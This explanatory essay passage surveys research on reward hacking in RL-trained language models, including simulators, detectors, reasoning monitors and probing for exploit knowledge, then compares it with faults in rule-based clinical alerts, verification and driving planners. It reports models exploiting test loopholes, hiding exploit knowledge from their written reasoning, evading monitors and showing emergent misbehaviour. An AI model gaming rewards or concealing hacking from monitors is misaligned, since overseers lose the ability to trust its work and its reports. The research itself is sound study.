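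The rate of hacking before training does not determine the halfway step. Some models that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach it than models that hacked less. Rewarding a hack on one problem can also encourage hacking on others, and this effect is much stronger for some problems than for others. In the runs with visible examples, blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than faulty solutions that happened to pass the examples, but hard-coding eventually became the dominant behaviour.

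SimHack, the simulator the paper is named after, tracks these effects. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a batch of simulated answers, adjusts the probabilities by rules learned from real runs, and repeats. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median halfway step for a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%, less than half the error of predicting from five real runs of the larger model. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because its runs never reached the halfway step and were recorded as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

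The forecasts were good enough to act on. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orders, and in real training these reached the halfway step 96.6% later, on average, than four ordinary orders. Nobody can make such a forecast for an edge case that nobody has thought of. But SimHack also requires that somebody has already found the loophole and can recognise its use, and it needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems.

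The CHERRL runs all used the same model size and the same bonus value, yet hacking started anywhere between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues trace the difference to how often each feature appeared in good answers. They took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and calculated an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is unrelated to quality.

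| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of tasks, features with higher ratios took hold sooner. With only six runs, chance alone would produce this order in both sets one time in 36, but the order also held with smaller and larger bonuses. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding a good answer reinforces everything in it. If good health answers tend to end warmly, ordinary training makes warm endings more common, and the judge's bonus soon applies to many answers. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so the reward for quality suppressed it for hundreds of steps.

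The two combinations without hacking were warm tone on instruction tasks and the fixed layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues think these features were so rare in those settings that the model might have needed much longer to discover them. A flaw in a reward, like a gap in written rules, can therefore go unexploited until it is discovered, so a training run without hacking is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

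### Which detectors found the hacking

Researchers can look for hacking without an independent measure by comparing a suspect model with a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried this, using small networks that people had already approved as the trusted models. Their detectors measured how differently the trusted and suspect networks acted in the same situations. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%.

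Every detector that Pan and colleagues report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, and scores ranged from 45% to 89%. The best detector on the pandemic task scored 88% there but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Each task included only 10 to 23 networks, so the figures are rough, but a team could not have known beforehand which detector to trust. Checking that the proxy agreed with the true reward would not have reliably revealed hacking either, because the two usually had a clear positive correlation even in networks that hacked.

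Wang and colleagues instead tested whether detectors could use a training log to find the step at which hacking began. The log contained the tasks, the answers and the overall reward, but neither the clean score nor the bonus. Their own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that can read any part of the log, run calculations and compare early answers with late ones. They also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with four models. Two simpler monitors read the trained model's written reasoning and final answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, judging each step separately, and one also saw the reward.

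| Detector | Health: tone | Health: phrases | Instructions: words | Instructions: layout | Health: self-praise | Instructions: self-praise | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference date | 68 | 91 | 116 | 301 | 460 | 478 | |
| RHDA (Qwen3.5-plus) | 75 | 86 | 132 | 383 | 454 | 482 | 0 |
| RHDA (Qwen3.5-397B) | 83 | 76 | 157 | 385 | 459 | 489 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Qwen3.5-plus) | 91 | 96 | 220 | 341 | 474 | 490 | 0 |
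| Claude Code (Sonnet) | 68 | 93 | 218 | 437 | 446 | 463 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Opus) | 90 | 110 | 151 | 121 | 450 | 470 | 0 |
| Claude Code (Haiku) | 101 | 100 | 150 | 331 | 158 | 490 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | missed | missed | 169 | 283 | missed | 332 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor with reward | missed | missed | 190 | 263 | missed | 290 | 3 |

Both reasoning monitors missed the reward hacking in all three health runs, even when they could see the reward. One of the rewarded phrases was "feel free", as in an invitation to ask more questions. In a single health answer, this looks polite. It becomes suspicious only when a comparison with earlier training steps shows that such endings have become routine. The agents could make that comparison. The monitors worked more like a Shewhart chart, which judges each sample separately, than like CUSUM, which adds up deviations over time.

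The agents read the finished log, including everything after hacking began, so an estimate of step 482 doesn't show that they could have detected hacking at that step. A live detector would have only the log up to then. All six runs contained hacking, so the table gives no false-alarm rate. The reasoning monitor dated self-praise to step 332, nearly 150 steps before the reference date, which may reflect an early trace of the behavior or a mistake that happened to look like early detection. Its estimates also varied between repeated trials, typically by more than 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

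The features that emerged earliest also looked the most like good work. The reasoning monitors flagged nothing in the two runs where they emerged soonest, so reward hacking that began early was not necessarily caught sooner.

Deng and colleagues point out that making a monitor's verdict part of the reward can also backfire, because training may teach the model to hide its hacking.

### Signals before the hacking

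A model may be able to recognise a loophole before it regularly uses one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested for this by questioning a model during training. Their main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter coding model and a set of incomplete tests with three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that is treated as equal to any correct answer. A complete set of tests independently measured whether the programs were correct.

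At intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed the model finished programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how a wrong program could get through. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. Three abilities emerged in order:

| Event | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Model judges whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Model predicts what the tests will accept | 47 |
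| Model explains how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Combined score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

Sustained hacking means that at least 25% of answers were hacks at two checks in a row. The combined score is the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions, and it preceded sustained hacking by about 40 steps.

The two earliest signals, judging programs and predicting test results, would make poor alarms by themselves because a model should also improve at both as it gets better at programming legitimately. The ability to explain an exploit is more specific to hacking, and it appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking. The threshold of 0.35 for the combined score only describes these runs. The order of events is the same at nearby thresholds, but a team using the score as an alarm would have to fix a threshold in advance and measure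 how often it gave false warnings.

Beigi and colleagues found better evidence in 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the combined score was low and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of answers but had a low combined score reached only 25%. The questions therefore helped predict later hacking in a way that the current hacking rate alone did not.

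About a third of the exploit knowledge that the questions brought out was missing from the model's written reasoning. At step 40, 82% of the reasoning about known hacks treated them as correct solutions. By step 200, only 14% did, and 74% acknowledged that the program was wrong. A monitor looking for admissions of cheating would have found few early on, when a warning would have been most useful.

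The complete tests might also have provided a warning. The share of programs that passed them peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Before outright hacks became dominant, more programs passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. These are the small deviations people expect from drift, and a team with the complete tests could have seen them without asking the model anything.

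Forty steps may take only about two and a half hours. This estimate is based on the larger model's runs in the SimHack collection, which averaged a little under four minutes a step, and it is rough because Beigi and colleagues trained a different model. An automatic monitor could pause training in that time, but a weekly review would come too late to prevent the hacking. The review could still prevent harm to users if it came before release.

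### After the hacking starts

Training that suppressed hacking did not remove the model's ability to hack. At about step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues continued training a copy of the model with the complete tests as the reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

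Anyone who watched only the answers would have concluded that the repair had worked. The combined score better indicated what would happen if the flawed reward returned, although as an alarm for current hacking it would have been wrong throughout those 80 steps. In other copies of the model, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes. Hacking shifted to the one left open, and after 60 steps between 49% and 61% of answers exploited it, depending on the loophole.

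Learned hacking may also come with other misbehaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's own programming training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. They first taught the models about the loopholes, using either instructions that described the hacks and told the models not to use them, or about 70,000 invented documents. They then trained the models on programming tasks that contained the loopholes.

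All four models learned to hack under most settings when given the instructions, and two of them did with the documents alone. Misbehaviour beyond the hacking itself was much less consistent. The model from one run misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called "frame colleague" but in no more than 6% on the other tests that Golechha and colleagues list for that run. In the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, misbehaviour increased little in one setting and decreased in another. In two models, the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so hacking was not the only possible cause.

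For early detection, the timing of misbehaviour matters more than the amount. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, misbehaviour on unrelated questions began to rise about 45 steps after the combined score did, roughly when sustained hacking began. Tests on unrelated tasks might therefore reveal hacking that the main tests missed, but they would probably not reveal it any sooner.

### What real projects lack

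The models in these experiments are small by current standards. SimHack's two models have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the main results of Beigi and colleagues come from a model with 14 billion. It is unclear whether larger models would give more or less warning. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger networks often hacked more, and sometimes in a completely different way. A more capable model might find a loophole in fewer steps, which would shorten the warning, or explain it more clearly when asked, which would help detection.

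The experimenters also knew where the loopholes were. Deng and colleagues could label every answer as a hack or not because they had built the environment. Beigi and colleagues' combined score depends on a collection of known hacks to ask about. A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody has a list of them. A project could plant a loophole of its own to test its monitors, but detecting that one would be little evidence that they could detect a loophole of another kind.

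The clean reference score is the hardest thing to replace. Wang and colleagues note that in real projects of this type the true quality of an answer is usually unobservable, and that hacking often becomes visible only after training has gone wrong. Several published detectors nevertheless depend on such a score. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports six detectors that together found 81.7% of the hacking in episodes labelled by experts. One raises an alarm when the proxy and the true objective stop moving together, and another compares their totals. Both require measuring the true objective, and a team that could do that easily would have less reason to train on a proxy.

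People can still grade a sample of answers. Suppose training has gone 50% past the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, losing 11% of the peak gain, and that the peak gain was one standard deviation of answer quality. With the hospital's allowance for false alarms, detecting this loss would take about 2,000 grades, even if the graders made no mistakes. A large company could afford that, but probably not every few training steps.

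Detecting reward hacking also depends on which models are compared. In the CHERRL experiments, the model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 43.2 after a run that rewarded warm tone, and 44.4 after a run that rewarded particular phrases. A team comparing either trained model with the original would have seen a small improvement. The loss shows up only in comparison with a run without the added bias, which reached 47.4, and a team that does not know about the bias has no such run.

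Replacing the human graders with another language model may not help, because that model can favor the same answers as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the same tasks without the bias.

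## What tests reveal about rule-based systems before they are used

Nobody could have found the hacks in the training experiments by reading the model beforehand, because training produced them. But people can look for gaps in written rules before the first real decision by reading the rules, using software to compare them with each other and sometimes proving what they will do.

### Comparing the rules with each other

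Suppose the invented hospital buys a valve that adjusts a patient's oxygen flow once a minute. Most patients should have an oxygen saturation of 94–98%, and patients with type II respiratory failure 88–92%. The engineers write four rules:

1. If the reading is below 94%, raise the flow by 1 litre a minute.
2. If the reading is above 98%, lower the flow by 1 litre a minute.
3. If the patient has type II failure and the reading is below 88%, raise the flow by 1 litre a minute.
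4. If the patient has type II failure and the reading is above 92%, lower the flow by 1 litre a minute.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself. The table shows which of them apply in each situation.

| Reading | No type II failure | Type II failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 88% | Rule 1 raises | Rules 1 and 3 both raise |
| 88–92% | Rule 1 raises | Rule 1 raises |
| 93% | Rule 1 raises | Rule 1 raises, rule 4 lowers |
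| 94–98% | No rule | Rule 4 lowers |
| 99–100% | Rule 2 lowers | Rules 2 and 4 both lower |

Software can fill in this table and find several flaws without any medical knowledge. Rules 1 and 4 contradict each other at 93%, rule 3 is redundant because rule 1 already handles its cases, and no rule covers an ordinary patient within the target range.

It would not flag the worst fault. If a patient with type II failure reads 90%, which is within the target range, rule 1 still gives more oxygen, which is the harm that critics of NEWS feared. No other rule applies there, so there is no contradiction to flag. A clinician looking at the table would probably notice the fault. The engineers might also fix it by accident, if they resolved the contradiction at 93% by limiting rules 1 and 2 to patients without type II failure. They would then add a fifth rule that leaves the flow unchanged when no other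 rule applies.

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program built to do this kind of check on ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised Stanford doctors on chemotherapy. In the paper's worked example, the program checks the rules for one drug's dose after someone has added one rule and deleted another. Seven rules set the dose, using three facts: whether the patient's blood counts were too low for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation.

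These facts give eight combinations. The program found a contradiction in one, a redundancy in another, and no rule for two more. All four involved low blood counts. In the contradiction, one rule reduced the dose because of the low counts and the other did not.

Suwa and colleagues ran their checker while building ONCOCIN, and it suggested missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The checker needed no test cases or working program. They note that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. But an expert still has to review the checker's reports, because only a contradiction is certain to be an error. A redundant rule may do no harm until somebody changes one copy but not the other, and a rule reported as missing may cover a combination of conditions that cannot occur.

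A table like this with twenty yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, avoid listing them all by treating each rule as a box in a space with one dimension for each input. Where two boxes overlap, two rules apply at once, and any space outside the boxes represents inputs that no rule covers. They tested their algorithms on large tables derived from credit-lending data.

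### Searching for inputs that break the rules

The table covers one decision at a time, but some faults appear only after a series of decisions. The valve can deliver 0 to 15 litres a minute, and the five rules do not keep the flow within that range.

An automated search is given a condition that must never occur and tries inputs until it occurs. A *breadth-first search* tries every possible single reading, then every sequence of two readings, and so on, so the first failure it finds takes the fewest readings. Here it would immediately find that a patient who reads 99% with the oxygen already off gets a flow of −1. Once the engineers had fixed that, it would find that 16 low readings in a row take the flow from 0 to 16. Replaying the records of stable patients might never produce that sequence. There are too many sequences of 16 readings to try separately, but the rules don't use earlier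 readings, so the search can treat all sequences that lead to the same flow as one.

*Specula* (2026) applies automated search to real software, using formal models of each program's core logic. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Searching the models produced 200 of the bugs, 187 of them through breadth-first search. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them, so the total may include some false alarms.

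Ordinary tests try far fewer inputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited program fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding systems, and overturned that result for 26.8% of them.

### Proving what the rules will do

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Suppose the engineers allow rules 1 and 3 to act only when the flow is below 15, and rules 2 and 4 only when it is above 0. They can then prove that the flow always stays between 0 and 15. A nurse has to start it in that range. If it is in range at one minute, it is also in range at the next, because an increase starts from 14 at most, a decrease starts from 1 at least, and rule 5 changes nothing. The proof therefore covers every possible series of readings, including those nobody has tried.

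Computers do most of this work for real controllers, and it can take them a long time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) concerns a driving system that must keep operating when a component fails. Checking every way two failures could occur together took seven days.

Proving that the valve brings patients into their target range would be harder, because the engineers would also need a mathematical model of how a patient responds to oxygen. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of written safety rules for self-driving cars, uses proof to cover every situation in the model and testing to provide evidence that the model behaves as expected.

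A proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little. If the engineers deleted rules 1 and 3, the valve would never give anyone more oxygen, but the flow would still stay between 0 and 15. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a real case in IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests, the program still passed verification. Another tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass.

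DafnyCert automatically searches for such gaps. It first tries to prove that the specification is strict enough. If that fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the changed versions that still pass verification, and runs them to look for wrong behaviour.

The engineers could complete the valve's specification by requiring the flow to rise by 1 when the reading is below target, fall by 1 when it is above, and otherwise stay the same, within the valve's limits. This rule determines the flow completely, so no program that behaves differently could pass.

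### An edge case that passes every check

A patient arrives from a house fire with carbon monoxide poisoning. An ordinary fingertip sensor cannot tell blood carrying carbon monoxide from blood carrying oxygen, so it reads 99% while the patient's organs are short of oxygen. The standard treatment is as much oxygen as possible, so a nurse sets the flow to 15. Rule 2 then lowers it by 1 every minute, and after 15 minutes the patient is breathing ordinary air.

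The repaired rules pass every check. Exactly one rule applies to a reading of 99%, no search can find an input that pushes the flow out of range, and the proof is still correct. But the specification refers only to the sensor reading, which is misleading for this patient. Replaying old records would reveal the fault only if the records included such a patient and somebody had recorded the right treatment.

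Bench-Capon describes this limit using the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between verification ("Are we building the product right?") and validation ("Are we building the right product?"). Bench-Capon thinks that ZOOKEEPER, a small set of rules for identifying animals, would probably pass both structural checks and tests on typical cases. For a medical system, typical cases are unlikely to include a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning.

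Testers can find some faults that proofs miss if they have correct answers from another source. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified. One encryption routine packed two bits of a message into each number, which was correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every required proof succeeded, and testers found the fault only when they compared the output with known answers for the larger versions.

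A program can also fail because of software its proof does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes *fuzzing* a verified version of the compression library zlib, or bombarding it with automatically generated inputs. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in the proof language Lean.

A doctor from a burns unit would probably spot the oxygen fault on first reading the rules, but the engineers would have to think of asking one.

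### Making the inputs gradually worse

Rules can also fail because their usual inputs become less reliable. In *A quantitative analysis of the robustness of knowledge-based systems through degradation studies*, Groot, ten Teije and van Harmelen (2005) propose measuring this with a *degradation study*, in which researchers make a system's data or knowledge increasingly incomplete or incorrect and record how its output changes. Groot and colleagues applied the method to a large vegetation-classification system and report that it can reveal "interesting and surprising properties".

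The decline can look abrupt or gradual depending on whose results the researchers average. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have type II failure, and the note recording this disappears from more and more of their files. If a tenth of the notes are missing, at most 0.1% of all the valve's decisions become wrong, and if all of them are missing, at most 1% do. A graph for the whole hospital would show a gradual decline. But a patient at 90% oxygen saturation whose note disappears goes straight from correct treatment to getting more oxygen every minute.

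### Hand-written and learned drivers in the same tests

Driving simulations allow a direct comparison between rule-based and learned controllers. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five planners, programs that choose a car's path and speed. PDM-Closed follows rules written by people. PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF learned by imitating human drivers, and CaRL learned by reinforcement.

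The learned planners had trained on data from North America and Singapore. Canevaro and colleagues tested all five on 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. In a separate experiment, they used familiar scenes but added random errors to the car's acceleration and steering that lasted long enough to push it off course. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

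| Planner | Familiar scenes | New cities | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 88.5 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| CaRL (reinforcement) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| PLUTO (imitation plus some rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 87.8 | 72.1 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 84.3 | 68.0 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 42.7 |

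The hand-written planner lost almost half its score in the new cities. It did better than the imitators but much worse than CaRL. Its main problem was excessive caution, which is usually fairly safe and is easy to notice because the car will not move. It made only about half as much progress as the human drivers, but it avoided causing a collision in 89% of scenes. CaRL and PLUTO matched that rate, while Diffusion Planner reached 79%.

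In the steering experiment, the written rules did not drop suddenly in performance as errors grew, despite their reputation for brittleness. PDM-Closed lost between 4 and 10 points at each step. PlanTF had the steepest fall, losing 25 points between small and medium errors. These figures are averages, however, and a single serious safety violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

The ranking also depends on the test. The figures above come from simulations in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. When other cars could react, PLUTO scored 63.0 in the new cities and PDM-Closed scored 50.0. Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed some scoring limits for the new cities, because the usual limits penalised safe human driving, so the scores there are not strictly comparable with those from familiar scenes. CaRL trained on a reward that closely matches the benchmark's score, so the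 benchmark is not a fully independent test of it.

Written rules have done better in other comparisons. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat the best learned planners of the time in simulated driving. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilt scenes of road works from dashcam videos, and in these PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points. However, a version of PLUTO with a rule-based safety mechanism scored highest, and *Dash2Sim* did not test CaRL.

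In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) isolated the planner more carefully. Each of sixteen hand-written planners replaced the learned planner in UniAD, a driving model that works from camera images, while the part that interprets the images stayed the same. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best scored 41.8 and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, while the learned planner scored 32.0 and hit one in 31. But when another car steered straight at them, both did badly, scoring 12.9 and 13.9. UniAD did not predict the other car's turn, so even a correct collision check relied on a wrong prediction, much as the oxygen valve relied on a misleading reading.

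The quality of a system's inputs may matter more than whether people wrote its rules or it learned them. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) compares how physics-based and learned detectors of radio-signal faults perform when conditions change. A learned detector that used a single measurement lost exactly as much accuracy as a physics formula that used the same one. This is mathematically unavoidable because both rank signals in the same order. Learned detectors that combined five measurements lost less than half as much on average.

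None of these driving studies measured how long faults took to detect. No published experiment appears to have put a hand-written and a learned controller through the same change and timed how long people or monitors took to notice each fault. Canevaro and colleagues describe one failure that a monitor might have caught. With large steering errors, Diffusion Planner's car drifted from the centre of its lane for several seconds before crossing into oncoming traffic. In Look's tests there was often less time to react. The learned planner crashed within four seconds in 125 of 436 runs, and the best hand-written planner did so in 70.

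*The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) measured detection delay, but for reinforcement-learning agents rather than rule-based systems. Across 168 trials with a disturbance to the agent or its environment, a monitor that tracked reward took a median of 184 observation windows to raise an alarm. One that tracked the step-by-step interaction between agent and environment took 42. A fair comparison of rule-based and learned systems would therefore need equally good monitors for both and a strict limit on false alarms. The monitors in these trials raised an alarm when a measurement moved more than three standard deviations from normal. If its values were independent from window to window and followed a bell curve, a single measurement would have about a 39% chance of triggering a false alarm within 184 windows.

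## How long faults in working rule-based systems went unseen

Many hospitals use written rules that show doctors an alert when a patient's file meets certain conditions. The software logs every alert, which gives researchers a record that the driving experiments lacked. They can use it to find when a rule went wrong and work out how long it took anyone to notice. Most of these rules have only a few conditions, so their failures should be easy to see if rule-based systems generally fail visibly.

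### Four failures at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Adam Wright found one by accident in February 2013 while demonstrating the hospital's records system. He was using an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert should appear when a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year. Wright tried several test patients who met both conditions, but no alert appeared.

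The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients who were taking the drug before the change kept the old code in their files, so their alerts continued. Patients who started later had the new code, but they would not have needed an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new one took their place. Wright and colleagues estimate that 33,293 alerts should have appeared while the fault lasted, but only 23,519 did.

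This was a rule-based system, and it declined gradually for more than two years without anyone noticing.

The discovery led the team to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. They saw immediately that an alert reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Someone had added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and left their values blank. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the alert could never appear. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working. Someone removed the extra conditions in 2011, well over a year before the researchers learned of the fault. Nobody recorded either change.

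The other two failures produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients, often several times each. The file of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the other, a separate service that sorted drugs into classes broke down after a server restart and stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. The system then advised doctors to prescribe antiplatelets to heart patients who were already taking them.

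| Alert | Cause | Start | How people found out | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for amiodarone patients | Change of drug code | November 2009 | Chance, in a demonstration | About 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Accidental edit | 2009 | Plot of old counts | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | Day of the upgrade | Users, immediately | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
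| Antiplatelets for heart patients | Failure of a separate service | 2012 | Users, almost immediately | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The same alert can appear many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected is much smaller than these totals.

All four failures were in written rules or the software around them, but users noticed only the ones that added alerts. Wright and colleagues compare a missing alert to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Any doctor can see that a baby boy does not need a mammogram, but to notice a missing alert, a doctor has to remember that it should have appeared.

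These faults were also hard to trace. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost at once, yet the staff took weeks to find the cause. Anyone could have read the lead alert's rule as it stood, but its history was hard to recover. The log that engineers were supposed to fill in by hand had no entry since 2006, and a fault in a second, automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. The researchers had to restore backup tapes from before and during the failure and compare the two versions of the rule.

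Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such failure and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of failures from users, 14 from their own use of the system, nine from regular testing, and six from reviewing reports on the alerts' performance. Eighteen were "not very" or "not at all" confident that their checks would catch every failure before it reached users.

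The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the percentages may not hold for hospitals in general. The survey also covers only failures that somebody had found. These were found mainly through user reports, and users seldom report missing alerts, so many faults that stopped alerts from appearing were probably still undiscovered.

### Plotting the counts

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) then searched systematically for failures in 226 alert rules used at Oregon Health & Science University's hospital. They examined how often each rule had produced an alert over five years. Together the rules had been active for 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one rule in use for one month). Kassakian looked at a graph of each rule's history and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The team then checked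 edit records, work logs and change notices, and questioned the staff who maintained the rules.

Four of the 21 were real malfunctions, and neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of them before. Eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not classify the other nine.

One alert reminded staff to give a flu vaccine before a patient went home. Analysts switched it off after each flu season, and in two seasons they forgot to switch it back on because the person who usually did it was on leave. Another alert checked that blood-cancer patients had a recorded height, which doctors need to calculate many chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing after March 2014 because the rule referred to a department that no longer existed in the scheduling system. A third, about antiplatelets, began producing at least twice as many alerts in October 2010, on the day somebody edited it.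 The edit should have reduced the number, and the pharmacy staff involved could not explain why it had increased.

The fourth concerned enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The hospital wanted doctors to order it through a standard form that recorded who was managing the treatment, so its engineers put a dummy entry for enoxaparin in the list of drugs. Choosing the dummy triggered an alert that led to the form. During routine maintenance in 2015, a new list replaced the dummy with the real entry, so doctors ordered the drug directly and got no alert. A few alerts still appeared because some doctors had saved the dummy entry among their favourites. The monthly number of alerts had ranged from about 60 to over 100 for years, then fell below 10. The fall began in May, but Kassakian and colleagues date the new list to July, so one of the dates is presumably wrong.

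A *control chart* can find a change like this automatically. For counts, the usual version assumes that alerts occur independently at a steady average rate, c. The standard deviation is then the square root of c, and the chart has two limits:

upper limit = c + 3√c

lower limit = c − 3√c

If the enoxaparin alert fired an average of 80 times a month, the standard deviation would be about 9 and the control limits about 53 and 107. A month with fewer than 10 alerts would be more than seven standard deviations below the mean. A monthly chart with limits set from the years when the alert worked would have shown the drop at the end of the first full month, and a weekly chart probably within a week or two.

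Kassakian and colleagues used four tests, one of which looks for a single point outside the limits. The others look for two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, eight in a row on the same side of the average, and six or more in a row that steadily rise or fall. These three catch smaller changes by combining several observations, as CUSUM does. The enoxaparin alert failed the two-out-of-three and eight-in-a-row tests but passed the single-point test. It may have passed because the team calculated one average for the whole record, including the months after the failure, which made the limits less sensitive than they would be on a live chart.

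### How good the charts were

The charts needed a period of steady behaviour to compare against, and only 154 of the 226 rules had one. Those 154 included 19 of the 21 that had looked odd on the graphs. The charts flagged 18 of those 19, along with 44 rules that had looked normal, so Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% (18 out of 19) and a precision of 29% (18 out of 62).

Both figures measure how well the charts matched one expert's judgement of which graphs looked odd, not how well they find broken rules. A healthy rule with a strange graph therefore counted as a correct detection. Nobody investigated the rules whose graphs looked normal, so a broken rule with an ordinary graph would have counted as healthy. A second expert agreed with the first on ten sample graphs, but that shows only that two people see the same things in a graph.

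The charts flagged three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They missed the one in the flu alert because its counts rise and fall with the seasons. Those three were among 62 flagged rules, so an analyst checking the list would have found about one confirmed malfunction for every 20 rules, plus any faults in the rules that nobody could classify.

The eight-in-a-row test seems to have caused much of the extra work. Eleven of the 18 rules failed only that test, and none of those 11 was a confirmed malfunction. If a working rule's count is equally likely to be above or below average each month, eight in a row on one side will happen by chance about once in 255 months, so 154 such charts would produce about seven false alarms a year. Real counts also drift for ordinary reasons, such as a clinic getting busier.

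Still, checking 62 rules once in five years is little work compared with leaving a broken alert in place for years. Checking soon after each change would also be easier. Kassakian and colleagues think they could have classified more of the nine unresolved cases if they had caught them at the time, because editing a rule in this system normally overwrote the old version.

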